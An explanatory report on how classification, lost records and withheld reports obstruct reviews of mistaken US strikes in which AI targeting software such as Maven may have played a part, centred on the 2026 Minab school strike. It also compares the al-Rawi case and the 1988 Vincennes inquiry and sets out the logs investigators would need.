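# How Secrecy Blocks Investigation of Mistaken Military Strikes Assisted by AI

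## What does a review of a mistaken strike involve, and what does AI change?

An after-action review is any inquiry into what a military strike hit, why the attackers chose that target and what should change. Most are routine, and the reviewers check whether the weapon had the intended effect. A few start because a monitoring group, a journalist or the military's own crews report that civilians died, and then the reviewers have to explain a mistake.

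Armed forces now choose many targets with AI decision support, which is software that finds, ranks or describes possible targets for people to decide on. A strike is AI-assisted if this software helped choose, check or prioritise the target, whether or not it caused an error. The US military relied on such software in its 2026 air campaign against Iran, but this does not show that the software caused the mistaken strikes.

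The United States publishes much of its targeting doctrine and many of its rules on reviewing strikes, which makes the American system the easiest to describe. (Since September 2025 the Department of Defense has also used the title Department of War, and recent documents carry either name.)

### From intelligence report to strike

Suppose an analyst reads a report that a walled compound outside a town houses a missile unit. *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the US Joint Chiefs of Staff's manual on targeting, describes the procedure that follows, though a September 2024 edition has since replaced it. The analyst nominates the compound as a possible target and opens an electronic target folder, a set of linked web pages that hold the intelligence, planning and legal material about the compound. Each regional command also keeps a target database, the official record of the sites it considers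 military objectives and the intelligence behind each entry.

The report on the analyst's screen may already be partly a product of software. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) traces the Pentagon's main targeting software back to 2017, when a project called Maven applied image recognition to drone footage to pick out possible militant hideouts. Its successor, Palantir's Maven Smart System, also does data fusion, combining radar signals, satellite and drone images, electronic communications and other sources into one picture of the battlefield.

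Once the folder meets a set standard of detail, the compound goes on a list of candidate targets. Commanders can then ask intelligence agencies to vet it, which means considering whether the site is what the folder describes. They request vetting where they see a high risk of mischaracterisation or a possible mix of civilian and military use. The Joint Chiefs advise against vetting every target because that would strain the agencies. An agency's doubts do not bind the commander. Validation is a separate check, normally by a board, that the target fits the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement (the orders on when troops may use force).

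The difference matters when the target folder is wrong. A validation board that reads "missile barracks" in the folder can correctly find that a missile barracks is a lawful target. Checking whether the building is still a barracks is largely left to vetting, and perhaps nobody asked for it. Staff also keep a no-strike list of protected places such as hospitals, schools and embassies, but the list doesn't protect a school that nobody has entered on it.

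Commanders of the air, land and sea forces then propose validated targets for a given period, and the overall commander approves a ranked list. Software can do the ranking. Klare reports that Anthropic's language model Claude was added to the Maven system in late 2024, which let commanders generate lists of targets by type, such as radar stations or senior commanders, and rank them by strategic importance. The government later barred Anthropic from military work and turned to OpenAI and others. Language models also summarise text, so a commander may read a paragraph about the compound instead of the reports behind it.

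Next, staff match a weapon to the target and estimate collateral damage, the likely harm to civilians and civilian buildings. Maven can propose the unit, the munition and the line of attack. If the description of the compound is wrong, the estimate can be low even when the building is full of children. Crews then plan the mission and carry out the strike. During the assessment that follows, software can again process the damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes. For targets that turn up at short notice, staff compress the same steps into the current day's operations, and the Joint Chiefs accept that such targets may get a less detailed description.

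The Pentagon has also tried software meant to protect civilians. The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026) describes a prototype assistant that analyses data on the civilians around an operation. In an Army exercise it reportedly cut the time needed for a civilian assessment by 97 per cent, though that figure doesn't show whether the assessments were accurate.

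### Three ways software can figure in an error

Suppose the compound was a school. The software may have made the error. For instance, an image-recognition model could have labelled the school's buses as missile carriers, leading the analyst to open a folder. To establish this, a reviewer needs the image, the label and proof that the label came before the analyst's judgement.

The software may instead have passed on an error already in its data. Suppose someone correctly labeled a compound "barracks" in a database years ago, and the soldiers have since moved out. Even software that is working properly can accept the entry, combine it with other data and place the compound high on a list of possible targets. An old entry that might have gone unread then reaches a commander and looks current and important. The reviewer has to trace the entry back to its author and last update, then forward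 through whatever the software did with it.

The remaining possibility is that the software only failed to catch the error. In that case, people picked the compound from their own files, and the system raised no alarm even though it held recent images of a playground. Whether that counts as a fault depends on what the military meant the software to do. If it was not designed to look for schools, missing one was not a malfunction, but a reviewer might still ask why it lacked that function.

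These can overlap, and official explanations tend to blur them. Officials attributed the February 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, to "human error", which can be true of the original mistake and still leave open whether software passed it on. A person's approval of a strike does not settle whether software contributed either, because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it. Klare cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets struck in Iran in 38 days, or about 340 a day. Many of those targets probably had folders long before the war, so a reviewer could not tell from the rate alone how much time anyone spent on a given target and would have to check each strike.

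### The kinds of review

Battle damage assessment is the three-phase US review of what a strike hit and what effect it had. Analysts first judge the physical damage, usually from images or the weapon's video. They then judge the functional damage, which is whether the target can still do its job. Finally, they judge the effect on the wider system, such as whether losing one missile base weakened the enemy's missile force. In each phase, analysts assume that the target was the right one. They can record the complete destruction of a compound without asking who was inside, although they must report any sign of civilian casualties they come across.

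Such a report, or one from outside, can lead to a civilian harm assessment, the military's own finding on whether a strike probably killed or injured civilians. The Department of Defense instruction *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response* (2023) sets the rules for the whole department. In an initial review, staff search operational data for a US strike that fits the reported date, time and place. If they find none, they may recommend going no further. If they find one, people who took no direct part in the strike gather evidence from military, other government and outside sources, and decide whether the strike "more likely than not" harmed civilians. The department chose that modest standard because wartime information is often incomplete, and it allows a finding of harm without imagery. The commander or a delegate approves the assessment or sends it back.

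The assessment is also supposed to document the causes of the harm, which makes it a natural place to ask about software. It does not decide whether anyone broke the law.

A commander who needs more information than the assessment provides can order a command investigation, a fact-finding inquiry that usually reports to the same commander. The department suggests one for questions the assessment left open, for possible misconduct that criminal investigators don't handle, and for complex or significant cases. The investigating officer can get good access to the evidence but is hardly independent of the people who control it.

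If credible information suggests that a crime caused the harm, staff must immediately suspend the assessment, preserve the evidence and notify the military's criminal investigators. Because a criminal inquiry is about individual guilt, it suits a case of deliberate killing much better than one in which a clerk, an analyst, a vendor and a ranking program each contributed a little to the harm.

An inspector general, who audits and investigates a government department from inside it, can examine the whole system instead of one strike. In May 2026 the DoD Inspector General (2026) published an evaluation of a 2022 plan for reducing civilian harm, which had 11 objectives and 133 actions. By February 2025 the department had mostly completed seven of the objectives and partly completed the other four. That month two senior officials proposed major changes to the programme. The secretary had announced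 no decision on them by April 2026, but parts of the department had already stopped funding a data platform for civilian harm, stopped holding the steering meetings and lost or reassigned many of the specialist staff. The inspector general concluded that the department may not comply with its own civilian-harm policy, which federal law requires it to have, and recommended a plan to fix that. The under secretary for policy did not agree that a plan was needed, and an inspector general cannot force a department to follow a recommendation.

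Civilian harm assessments are now carried out less fully than written policy describes. The Department of War (2026) confirms in its annual report on its Civilian Protection Center of Excellence that the centre had nine staff left by the end of the 2025 fiscal year. It had 40 in January 2025, according to The Intercept, and the civilian-harm team at Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, went from ten people to one. *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (Rose and Allam, 2026) reported in August that the cuts might be partly reversed.

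### Secrecy levels and the double black box

The lowest barrier covers controlled unclassified information, which is material that the government has not classified but still restricts under some law, regulation or policy. The inspector general's evaluation has redactions on this ground because the department judged parts of it unfit for release outside the executive branch.

Officials classify a document as confidential, secret or top secret according to how much they expect its release could damage national security. Secret means serious damage, and top secret means exceptionally grave damage. A special access programme is a compartment of secret information open only to named people, who also need the ordinary clearance. An officer with a top-secret clearance may therefore have no right to read the files of a programme down the corridor, or even to know that it exists.

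The rules for judging a strike may be secret too. In a list of their directives, the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2017) marked the standing rules of engagement and the procedure for approving sensitive targets as secret. The 2023 instruction still requires civilian harm assessments for all US operations "regardless of sensitivity or security protections", but secrecy limits who may take part in them and who may read the results.

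Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, argues that AI makes this worse. In the Just Security essay *The Double Black Box*, Deeks describes national security decisions as one black box, because classification and weak oversight keep outsiders from seeing into them. AI systems are a second, because users and even programmers generally cannot tell how a system reached its recommendation. The double black box is the use of opaque AI inside secret government activity. Insiders at least understand what they did under ordinary secrecy, but Deeks argues that they may not fully understand it when AI is involved.

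*Losing public law values*, the Miller Center's excerpt from Deeks's 2025 book, explains that a government lawyer can ask a human planner what the planner weighed, but has a harder time learning what an algorithm weighs or what data a contractor used to train it. The engineers who set the system's priorities gain influence over operations. Blame also becomes harder to place, a problem Deeks calls "double unaccountability." Observers of a drone strike often cannot tell whether the Defense Department or the CIA carried it out, and AI adds a chain of developers and vendors, whom the Freedom of Information Act does not cover. Deeks recalls that the office of the Director of National Intelligence once misunderstood how the National Security Agency's surveillance tools worked, though they were much simpler than AI, and misinformed the court that oversees them.

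The inner box may matter less for reviewing a mistaken strike, though, than its name suggests. A reviewer who has the image, the software's label and a record of what the analyst did next can establish that the software mistook a school for a barracks without knowing why it did. Knowing why matters for repairing the model, and for a lawyer who must approve its use in advance. Patel (2025), reviewing Deeks's book in *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI*, points out a more awkward problem: existing rules for notifying Congress are written for separate, identifiable actions, while battlefield AI may run continuously in the background. A reviewer looking for "the AI decision" behind a strike may find only weeks of changing lists.

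### Four points at which a review can fail

1. **Nobody makes the record.** The software may keep no log of what it recommended, or the military may have no means of taking in a complaint. After the US attack on Venezuela in January 2026, the monitoring group Airwars tried to submit evidence of civilian casualties to the responsible command and learned that it had no mechanism for such reports, according to The Intercept.

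2. **The record exists, but the people who hold it do not share it within the military.** A defence official told The Intercept that the Pentagon's civilian protection centre was "boxed out" when it tried to examine strikes from the 2025 campaign in Yemen.

3. **The military withholds the record from overseers**, meaning Congress, the courts and inspectors general. Deeks notes that Congress often has difficulty gaining access to secret programmes. With AI the trouble starts earlier, because, as Patel summarises the argument, legislators may not even know which incidents to investigate.

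4. **The government withholds the record from the public.** The Pentagon's study of lessons from the Yemen campaign is classified. It does publish totals, and according to CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026), the figure for 2025 leaves out deaths from strikes on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific. Airwars tracked reports of at least 224 civilians killed in Yemen alone that spring. The counts may differ in method as well as in candour, and outsiders would need the underlying files to find out which.

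A remedy for one of these failures may not fix another. Giving an outside reviewer every clearance does not help if nobody saved the log. Officers who answer Congress in good faith can still mislead it if the explanation is in a classified compartment they were never allowed to access.

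## What is known, and what has been withheld, about the strike on the Minab school?

The inquiry into the Minab school strike has run into at least three of these failures. Central Command kept evidence from other parts of the military, members of Congress spent months asking for a report they did not receive, and the public has seen none of the findings. Nobody outside the government can tell whether the military also failed to record what its software did, which is the remaining failure. Most of what outsiders know comes from anonymous officials, who disagree on some basic points.

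### The strike and the death toll

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war with Iran, Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. The school shared a block with a naval base of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, in a building that was once part of the base. The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026) used satellite images to date the wall between the school and the base to 2015, and found that the school had separate entrances by early 2016. The New York Times (2026) also found that the school had a painted sports field and blue and pink walls.

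Accounts of the attack conflict. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) reports two missiles, AP (2026) at least one, and Just Security's legal analysis *When Intelligence Fails* three. In Just Security's account, the principal reportedly moved pupils into a prayer room after the first missile and phoned their parents, and the second missile hit that room. A father who spoke to The Washington Post remembered the school phoning before anything had hit it, then three or four explosions in quick succession. (A local media organisation with government ties sat in on the interview.) The Navy's launch times would probably settle whether minutes passed between the missiles. If they did, investigators would need to establish whether anybody looked at the first hit before the others arrived.

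The death toll is uncertain too. The Minab prosecutor's final count, which Crust News relayed in October, is 156: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and an unborn child. Iranian state media gave 168 children and 14 teachers, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). In March, Iranian officials reported a total of at least 175, while OPB's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) gave at least 165. The state media figure includes 48 more children than the prosecutor's, a difference that is hard to explain by rounding or late deaths in hospital. The prosecutor's count is probably better because it is more recent and gives a breakdown. The monitoring group Airwars has compiled a file naming individual victims. Most reports describe a girls' school,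 but 73 of the 120 pupils on the prosecutor's list were boys.

### A preliminary answer within two weeks

Reuters reported on 5 March that an initial internal military inquiry had already found US forces likely responsible for the strike (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Two days later, President Trump told reporters that Iran had carried out the strike. He then suggested, wrongly, that Iran might have its own Tomahawk missiles.

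On 11 March, The New York Times published the preliminary finding that officers at Central Command had created the coordinates for the strike from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA). The DIA's "target coding" still labelled the school as a military target. Investigators did not yet know how the old data had reached Central Command, whether the DIA had anything newer, or who had failed to check. They were also looking at the work of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which handles satellite imagery, because intelligence officers are supposed to update old DIA data with its images.

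The sources did not agree on what the Pentagon thought the building was. The New York Times's sources said the Pentagon thought it was part of a naval base. One person told The Washington Post that the military had identified the building as a factory and approved it as a target. Another knew of an arms depot on the target list in the same area, but could not say whether the missiles had missed the depot or someone had mistaken the school for it. Mislabeling the school would be an intelligence failure, while hitting the wrong building may be a failure of aim or mapping. The sentence or two describing the building in the target database would do much to show which mistake occurred, but the government has not released it.

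It is also unclear who was responsible for keeping that entry current. Each entry in the DIA's database has an agency responsible for maintaining it. A person familiar with the process told The Washington Post that, for the school, this was probably either the DIA or Central Command's intelligence staff.

By then the government had opened a formal investigation. OPB reported that a US official expected it to take months and to include interviews with everyone from planners and commanders to those who carried out the strike. According to AP, more than 45 Democratic senators wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth the same day to ask whether the United States was culpable and what earlier analysis of the building existed.

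### The report stops at Central Command

The Pentagon gave the inquiry to a general from outside Central Command, whom it has not named. Cohen reported for CNN in July, in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, that the general had submitted a first version in April, according to members of Congress, and that Central Command had held it since. Choosing an outsider gave the inquiry some independence, but the report then went to the command whose officers had drawn up the coordinates.

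Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, told Congress on 19 May that the investigation was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). He called the case "complex" because, he said, the school was on an active cruise missile base. But satellite images show the school behind its own wall, with its own entrances. Cooper may have seen intelligence that supports his description, but outsiders cannot check.

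In June, senators tried to pressure Hegseth by adding a clause to their draft of the annual defence bill that would restrict three-quarters of his travel budget until Congress received details of the strike. Bloomberg Government's *Senators Seek to Pressure Hegseth on Iran Girls' School Strike* (2026) described the clause as a sign of frustration in both parties. It also emerged around this time that the Pentagon might classify the report, according to Reader Supported News' *Pentagon*. Trump's account kept changing. In June he said both that mistakes happen in war and that "I don't think it was us."

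On 13 July more than two dozen Democratic senators, led by Kirsten Gillibrand, asked for the findings within a week. They wanted Central Command to finalise the investigation, and they asked for a briefing for Congress, an unclassified version for the public and a plan of specific corrective actions. A Pentagon official told Stewart and Ali that the investigation was "ongoing".

That was three months after the general had reportedly handed in the report. A US official told Cohen that the failures behind the strike went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps, so they needed further examination. This is a plausible reason for the delay, because working out who should have updated a database entry over a decade, across two or three agencies, is slow. It is a weaker reason for withholding a short unclassified account of the facts investigators had established in March.

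### The missing damage assessment and the locked-down interviews

Cohen reported mainly on the unfinished battle damage assessment. Three sources said that analysts had finished the first two phases within a week of the strike, and that these already indicated US responsibility. As of early July, nobody had ordered the third phase, in which analysts, usually from the DIA, review all the relevant satellite imagery and other intelligence. The sources called the omission unprecedented for a noteworthy strike.

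Service members involved in the strike had meanwhile given interviews for the separate investigation. According to the sources, Central Command "locked down" these interviews, and only a handful of officers could see them. The sources pointed out that this kept the material from commanders who were still bombing Iran and could have used it to avoid repeating the mistake.

A US official disputed that anyone had skipped a step. The official said that the investigation superseded the third phase and that the two could not run at the same time, because the incident clearly needed to be investigated by a body outside Central Command with no ties to the agencies involved in the strike. One of the sources replied that both could have run together if leaders had wanted that.

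The official's point is reasonable, because the DIA had supplied the faulty label and its analysts would have been reviewing their own agency's error. That is a reason to have someone else examine the imagery, and whether the investigation did so is not public. The sources instead believed that leaders wanted to avoid a repeat of what happened in 2025. That year, a third-phase DIA assessment found that US strikes on Iranian nuclear sites had not "obliterated" Iran's capabilities, contradicting the president. The finding leaked, the White House and Hegseth were furious, and the DIA's director, General Jeffrey Kruse, later lost his job. The sources were inferring the leaders' motive, and no public document confirms it.

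The missing phase may also matter less than the withheld interviews. One source conceded that a DIA review would not have determined fault, though investigators could have used it as evidence. It would probably have revealed even less about software, since imagery can show that the building was a school but not how it got onto a commander's screen.

### July to November

Senator Tim Kaine asked more specific questions in a letter to Hegseth on 24 July, five months after the strike (Kaine, 2026). He asked how analysts can report concerns about a target, how the department reviews a target after someone raises a concern, and why the school had stayed on the list for years. His other four questions were about when the report would come out, what stage it had reached, who still had to sign off and by what criteria. Kaine asked for answers by 14 August.

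In September a United Nations fact-finding mission reported that it had reasonable grounds for considering the Minab attack an American war crime. According to Crust News, the mission also found that the school was clearly identifiable and that the failure to update the database "went beyond mere negligence". The State Department dismissed the mission's report as not credible.

On 15 October, Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff the investigation would be published after the midterm elections of 3 November at the earliest. Crust News, a small outlet openly hostile to the administration, summarised the story the next day. According to the outlet's summary, the investigation's report had been nearly finished for months and attributed the strike to flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and an overreliance on AI. If the advisers did give that instruction, a need for further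 examination does not explain it, because the time needed for that work would not depend on the date of an election.

On 26 November, after the elections and nearly nine months after the strike, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reported that the Pentagon had still not released its findings.

### Why the school was still a target

The database entry was presumably accurate when written, but nobody updated it. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation, describes the official target database as a 1980s system that still depends heavily on people typing in updates. An automated replacement is years behind schedule, and Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office, had flagged long-standing deficiencies by 2020. Staff reviewed the Minab building several times without correcting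 its entry. Officials told The New York Times that the DIA had concentrated on Iran's missiles, China and North Korea, and much less on Iran's navy.

In 2019, one analyst flagged changes at the site in a digital intelligence tool, but the tool was not linked to the target database, and the note never reached commanders. According to the Los Angeles Times, at least two intelligence databases have never been linked to the target database.

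The New York Times reported that the imagery used was seven years old, according to The Decoder, which would date it to about 2019. By then the wall had been standing for at least three years, the school had its own entrances, and a play area had been visible on Google Earth since 2017. The age of the pictures therefore does not explain the mistake, unless they were older than reported or too coarse to show these features. Somebody may have looked at the pictures and not recognised a school, or nobody may have checked them for one. The images and any notes the reviewers made would help to show which happened.

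On 7 July CNN reported that commanders had received warnings about out-of-date intelligence. Its three sources said that alerts in the Pentagon's platform for developing targets told senior officers the targets "needed to be re-vetted", as Common Dreams quoted them. The officers reportedly bypassed the alerts for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets for the start of the war. Two of the sources said this contributed directly to the strike on the school.

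If this is right, the military had two pieces of information that nobody put together. The alerts showed that the intelligence was old. The analyst's note, which was in another system, was the only known internal warning that this particular site had changed. A commander who dismissed an alert would have known that the building's entry needed checking, but may have had no reason to suspect that the building was a school.

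The Decoder reports that it remains unclear whether Central Command asked for the target to be vetted, which is optional. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping vetting on the first day of a new campaign would be unthinkable. But three people familiar with the process told The Washington Post that older targets may not have been vetted again because of the operation's speed and scale. If officers bypassed an alert asking for a new check, as CNN reported, that would fit the Post's account better. Any request for vetting, and any replies from the agencies, would be in the target folder.

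These details affect who could be held legally liable. Just Security concluded from the preliminary finding that the strike was hard to reconcile with the duty to do everything feasible to verify a target, but that a war crimes case would need proof of intent. It considered commanders unlikely to be liable without evidence that someone had specifically warned them of the misclassification. The alerts that CNN described come closer to such a warning than anything known in March, but on the public evidence they fall short because they concerned the age of the intelligence. Just Security considered a military charge of dereliction of duty more realistic, if investigators could tie the failure to update the data to a particular person. Identifying that person again depends on the edit history of one database entry.

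### The dispute over AI

Officials told The New York Times in March that investigators had examined whether AI models, data-crunching programs or other technical means of gathering intelligence were to blame. The officials thought this unlikely and attributed the strike to a common human error.

A week later, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) made a fuller case for this view, relying on former military officials and people familiar with aspects of the campaign. A fixed compound like the one in Minab would have been on a target list that the United States had compiled over decades. The military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets, so it had little need for AI to find a naval base. An image comparison or a simple internet search could have revealed the school, so AI might well have prevented the strike. A similar mistake happened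 without a language model in 1999, when the CIA supplied wrong targeting data, drawn partly from old maps, and an American airstrike hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

This is a good argument against the idea that software picked out the school by itself, but a less convincing one that software played no part, because an old target can still reach a commander through a new system. The Washington Post reported that during planning for the war, Maven suggested targets, issued precise coordinates and ranked the targets by importance. According to The Decoder, Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Albergotti's sources may be right about where the error began without knowing what Maven did with it.

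The October account seems to conflict with the March one. "Overreliance on AI" could mean that officers assumed Maven had checked how old its data was, that they accepted its rankings without opening the folders, or that the command assigned too few people to review targets because it trusted the software. None of these rules out an original human error. The public has only a journalist's secondhand summary of the finding, and the passage in the report that explains the phrase would clarify it more than the debate so far has.

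There is little to suggest that the software made the error. The New Arab infers from satellite images that the compound entered the database well over ten years ago, which would be before Project Maven began. However, the military added hundreds of locations to the target set in the weeks before the war, and a person familiar with the planning told The Washington Post that it was not clear whether the school was among them. If it was, a person or a program nominated it again at that point. The nomination record and the dated history of the database entry would show who or what nominated it and when, but neither is public.

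The explanation that best fits the public evidence, though nobody has proved it, is that the software passed on an existing error. Just Security suggests that if Maven took in old DIA labels without checking them, it may have "laundered" the mistake into the strike plan by making it look more reliable than it was. Rebecca Crootof, a law professor at the University of Richmond, thinks bad data probably led to the strike. In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (2026), Crootof argues that the fault lies in how the Pentagon designed its decision process, and that AI makes a bad process worse by adding speed, scale and automation bias. Crootof and the former officials both blame people, but they disagree about whether the software mattered.

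The critics O'Connor interviewed worry mainly about speed. US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a former State Department official, said operators had very little time to review each target and that mistakes were bound to follow. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, has found that such harm often comes from unchallenged false assumptions. He warned that AI that copies existing military tasks can speed up that kind of error.

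All this is about the campaign as a whole, and to apply it to the Minab building, a reviewer would need Maven's log for that target. The log should show whether the school appeared on a list that Maven generated, how high it ranked, what description the approving officer saw and how long the officer spent on it. It would also clear up a discrepancy about the coordinates. The New York Times reported that Central Command officers created them, while The Washington Post describes Maven as issuing coordinates for the campaign's targets.

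**Did the software fail to catch the error?** Critics say the software did not surface the warnings. That is true of the analyst's note, which was in a tool with no link to the target database, but CNN reported that the alerts did appear and people bypassed them. It is not known whether Maven could read the tool that held the note. The public record lacks the alert log, including who dismissed each warning and the reason given. It also does not show whether the alerts stayed attached to a target once it moved from the development platform to a commander's list. The published accounts do not identify that platform as Maven.

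Human reviewers had another chance to catch the mistake when, according to Albergotti, they would have looked over the targets in the last 24 to 48 hours before the strike. If anything had seemed odd, they would normally have asked for a computer-vision check, in which software looks for changes between satellite images from different dates. Such a check could well have picked up the new wall. Military experts told Albergotti that it was unclear whether anyone had asked for one, and a reviewer with only old information would have had little reason to. Records of any requests would show whether someone did. The software might also have run the comparison automatically, but Lewis told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, "so they don't get them". The contracts and requirements for Maven would show whether that was true here.

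Congress could demand any of these records, but its interest in the software has been uneven. On 12 March more than 120 House Democrats asked Hegseth what part AI had played in selecting targets, assessing intelligence and making legal determinations, according to Common Dreams' *Did US Military Rely on AI Targeting for Bombing of Iranian School?*. Kaine's seven questions in July did not mention software. In NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don't Know How AI Is Being Used*, Mike Rogers, who chairs the House Armed Services Committee, admitted to not knowing enough about how the Pentagon uses AI to say whether a person always approves a strike, and added, "I'm not looking for detail like that."

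## What records would show whether software contributed to an error, and are they kept?

On the night of 2 February 2024, the United States attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria after a drone killed three people at an American base in Jordan. In al-Qaim, an Iraqi town near the Syrian border, a missile hit a parked car and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student standing a few metres away. Later that month Schuyler Moore, then Central Command's chief technology officer, told Bloomberg that machine-learning algorithms from Project Maven had helped identify that night's targets.

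The military accepted that it had killed al-Rawi by mistake, and in January 2025 it sent the family condolences. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), a joint investigation with The Independent, asked Central Command whether AI had caused the error. A spokesperson replied that an internal investigation had found "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process". The spokesperson added that the command had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes Moore had described.

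These answers are compatible, which is more worrying than the apparent contradiction Airwars sees in them. A command that does not record its use of AI will find no indication of AI in any strike, even one where AI was used. The first answer is therefore only as reliable as the search behind it. Airwars has read hundreds of the military's civilian harm assessments and found none that examined the technology behind the choice of target. If the al-Rawi investigation was like the others, nobody checked whether AI had a role in choosing the target.

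The second answer has several possible meanings. Jessica Dorsey, a professor of international law at Utrecht University, took it to mean that the military keeps no record of its targeting assessments and cannot trace the intelligence behind a strike (*AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes*, The Independent, 2026). That may be right, but the record could exist in another agency or in a compartment closed to the spokesperson's office, or the spokesperson may only have meant that nobody could match this strike to Moore's remarks. Wider access would help a reviewer only if a record exists.

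A complete record might show that the software was not at fault. The car may have been a lawful target that Maven, or a person, identified correctly. According to The Independent, al-Rawi had stepped out of the house seconds before the strike, so the estimate of civilian harm may have been sound when staff made it. Central Command said it found no errors in that estimate or in the analysts' vetting. Outsiders cannot check any of this, and the public evidence establishes only that AI may have assisted the strike.

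### What the Navy could reconstruct in 1988

Investigators once had much better records. On 3 July 1988, during a gun battle with Iranian small boats, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf with about 290 people on board. The crew believed they were firing at an Iranian F-14 fighter diving towards the ship. The ship's Aegis system, which tracks aircraft by radar and controls its missiles, recorded the whole engagement on magnetic tape.

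The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) describes how the inquiry team, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, used the tapes. A courier took them to a naval laboratory in Virginia two days after the shooting, under a documented chain of custody. Analysts there copied them almost in full and recovered the aircraft's position, height and speed second by second, the "button actions" of the operators at the ship's command consoles, and the data on those operators' read-outs. Fogarty's team then compared this timeline with the crew's testimony.

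The system's data contradicted the crew's accounts. The officer coordinating tactical information had repeatedly reported that the aircraft was losing height, and several colleagues remembered the same. One of them recalled it at 7,800 feet and descending at 445 knots, when the system showed it at 12,000 feet and climbing at 380 knots. The captain's main adviser on air defence had the correct height on the console in front of him, but relied on what colleagues were calling out. "Data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people," he testified. The large screen the captain was watching could not show changes in height.

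Without the tapes, the official account might have stayed wrong. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, first told the public that the plane was diving and outside its normal air corridor. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* contrasted these statements with Fogarty's findings that the plane was climbing and inside the corridor. The tapes also largely cleared the Aegis system. Crowe concluded that it had performed as designed, though he recommended redesigning its displays so that a captain could find the vital data faster.

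The recordings still had gaps. Analysts could not extract data from the display system used by the captain and two senior officers, so nobody could establish what those three did at their consoles. Investigators also could not determine from the tapes why the crew reported an F-14. An operator had briefly seen a military identification code on a separate device, but the main system never attached that code to the airliner. The device was most likely still pointed at the airfield and picked up a military aircraft on the ground, but investigators could not verify this. They also could not tell from the recordings why trained people saw a descent that did not happen. Fogarty called in a psychiatrist and a physiologist, and a reviewing general accepted their suggestion that stress and expectation had distorted what the crew perceived.

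Iran Air 655 was easier to investigate than a mistaken target in an air campaign today. The relevant events all happened on a few ships in about seven minutes, and Aegis followed fixed rules that engineers could read. Today, the data behind a target folder may have built up over ten years in several agencies, and a machine-learning model can change from one week to the next. Still, the Navy had a usable electronic record within days and the defence secretary approved the report within seven weeks, while the inquiry into the Minab school strike had produced no public findings after nearly nine months.

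### The records a reviewer needs

For an AI-assisted strike, the equivalent of the Vincennes tapes would be a log with at least the following entries.

| Record | What it settles |
|---|---|
| Model version and settings | Which software ran that day, and which test results apply to it |
| Inputs and their dates | Whether the software worked from old or wrong data |
| Output and confidence score | What the software recommended, and how strongly |
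| What the operator saw | Whether the date, the image or a warning reached the person deciding |
| Time spent | Whether the person had a realistic chance to check |
| Overrides | Whether people rejected recommendations, and which ones |
| Later model updates | Whether the developer has changed the software since, and whether the fault remains |

Investigators need the software's original output, because people remember it in simplified form. That output is central to one case from 2019. During the American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, helicopters fired on a vehicle carrying three men whom survivors and relatives describe as farm labourers on their way home. Two died, and the third, Barakat, lost an arm. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that the Maven software had detected the vehicle after human observers missed it, and that the ground commander then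 called in the attack. Maven's role became public only in 2026, in a book by the journalist Katrina Manson. The military rejected Barakat's claim and has never released the results of a second review.

The statement that "AI detected the vehicle" could mean that Maven marked the object as "vehicle" or that it marked the object as a threat. In the first case, the software was right and a person decided that the vehicle was hostile. In the second, the software contributed to the error.

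A confidence score, the number a model attaches to its own output, needs even more context. A score of 0.9 does not necessarily mean a 90 per cent chance of being right. The chance that an alarm is right depends heavily on how rare the target is. Suppose a model finds 90 of every 100 missile carriers and wrongly flags 2 of every 100 ordinary lorries. In a district with 10 carriers and 990 lorries, it flags 9 carriers and about 20 lorries, so more than two-thirds of its alarms are false even though its error rates seem low. These figures are invented, but American officials told Bloomberg that Maven's accuracy could fall below 30 per cent in some conditions. Airwars names desert like that of western Iraq, where al-Rawi died, as one of them. A reviewer would want the model's test results for that sort of terrain and season, as well as the score on the day.

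Records have to list what the operator saw separately from what the system produced. On the Vincennes, the aircraft's correct altitude was in the system and on several consoles, but not on the captain's big screen. In a targeting program, the date of an image might be two clicks away from the map on which the commander approves the strike. An investigator with only a log of the underlying data could then conclude that the commander knew the date, even if the commander never saw it. Saving the screen, or enough information to rebuild it, avoids this mistake.

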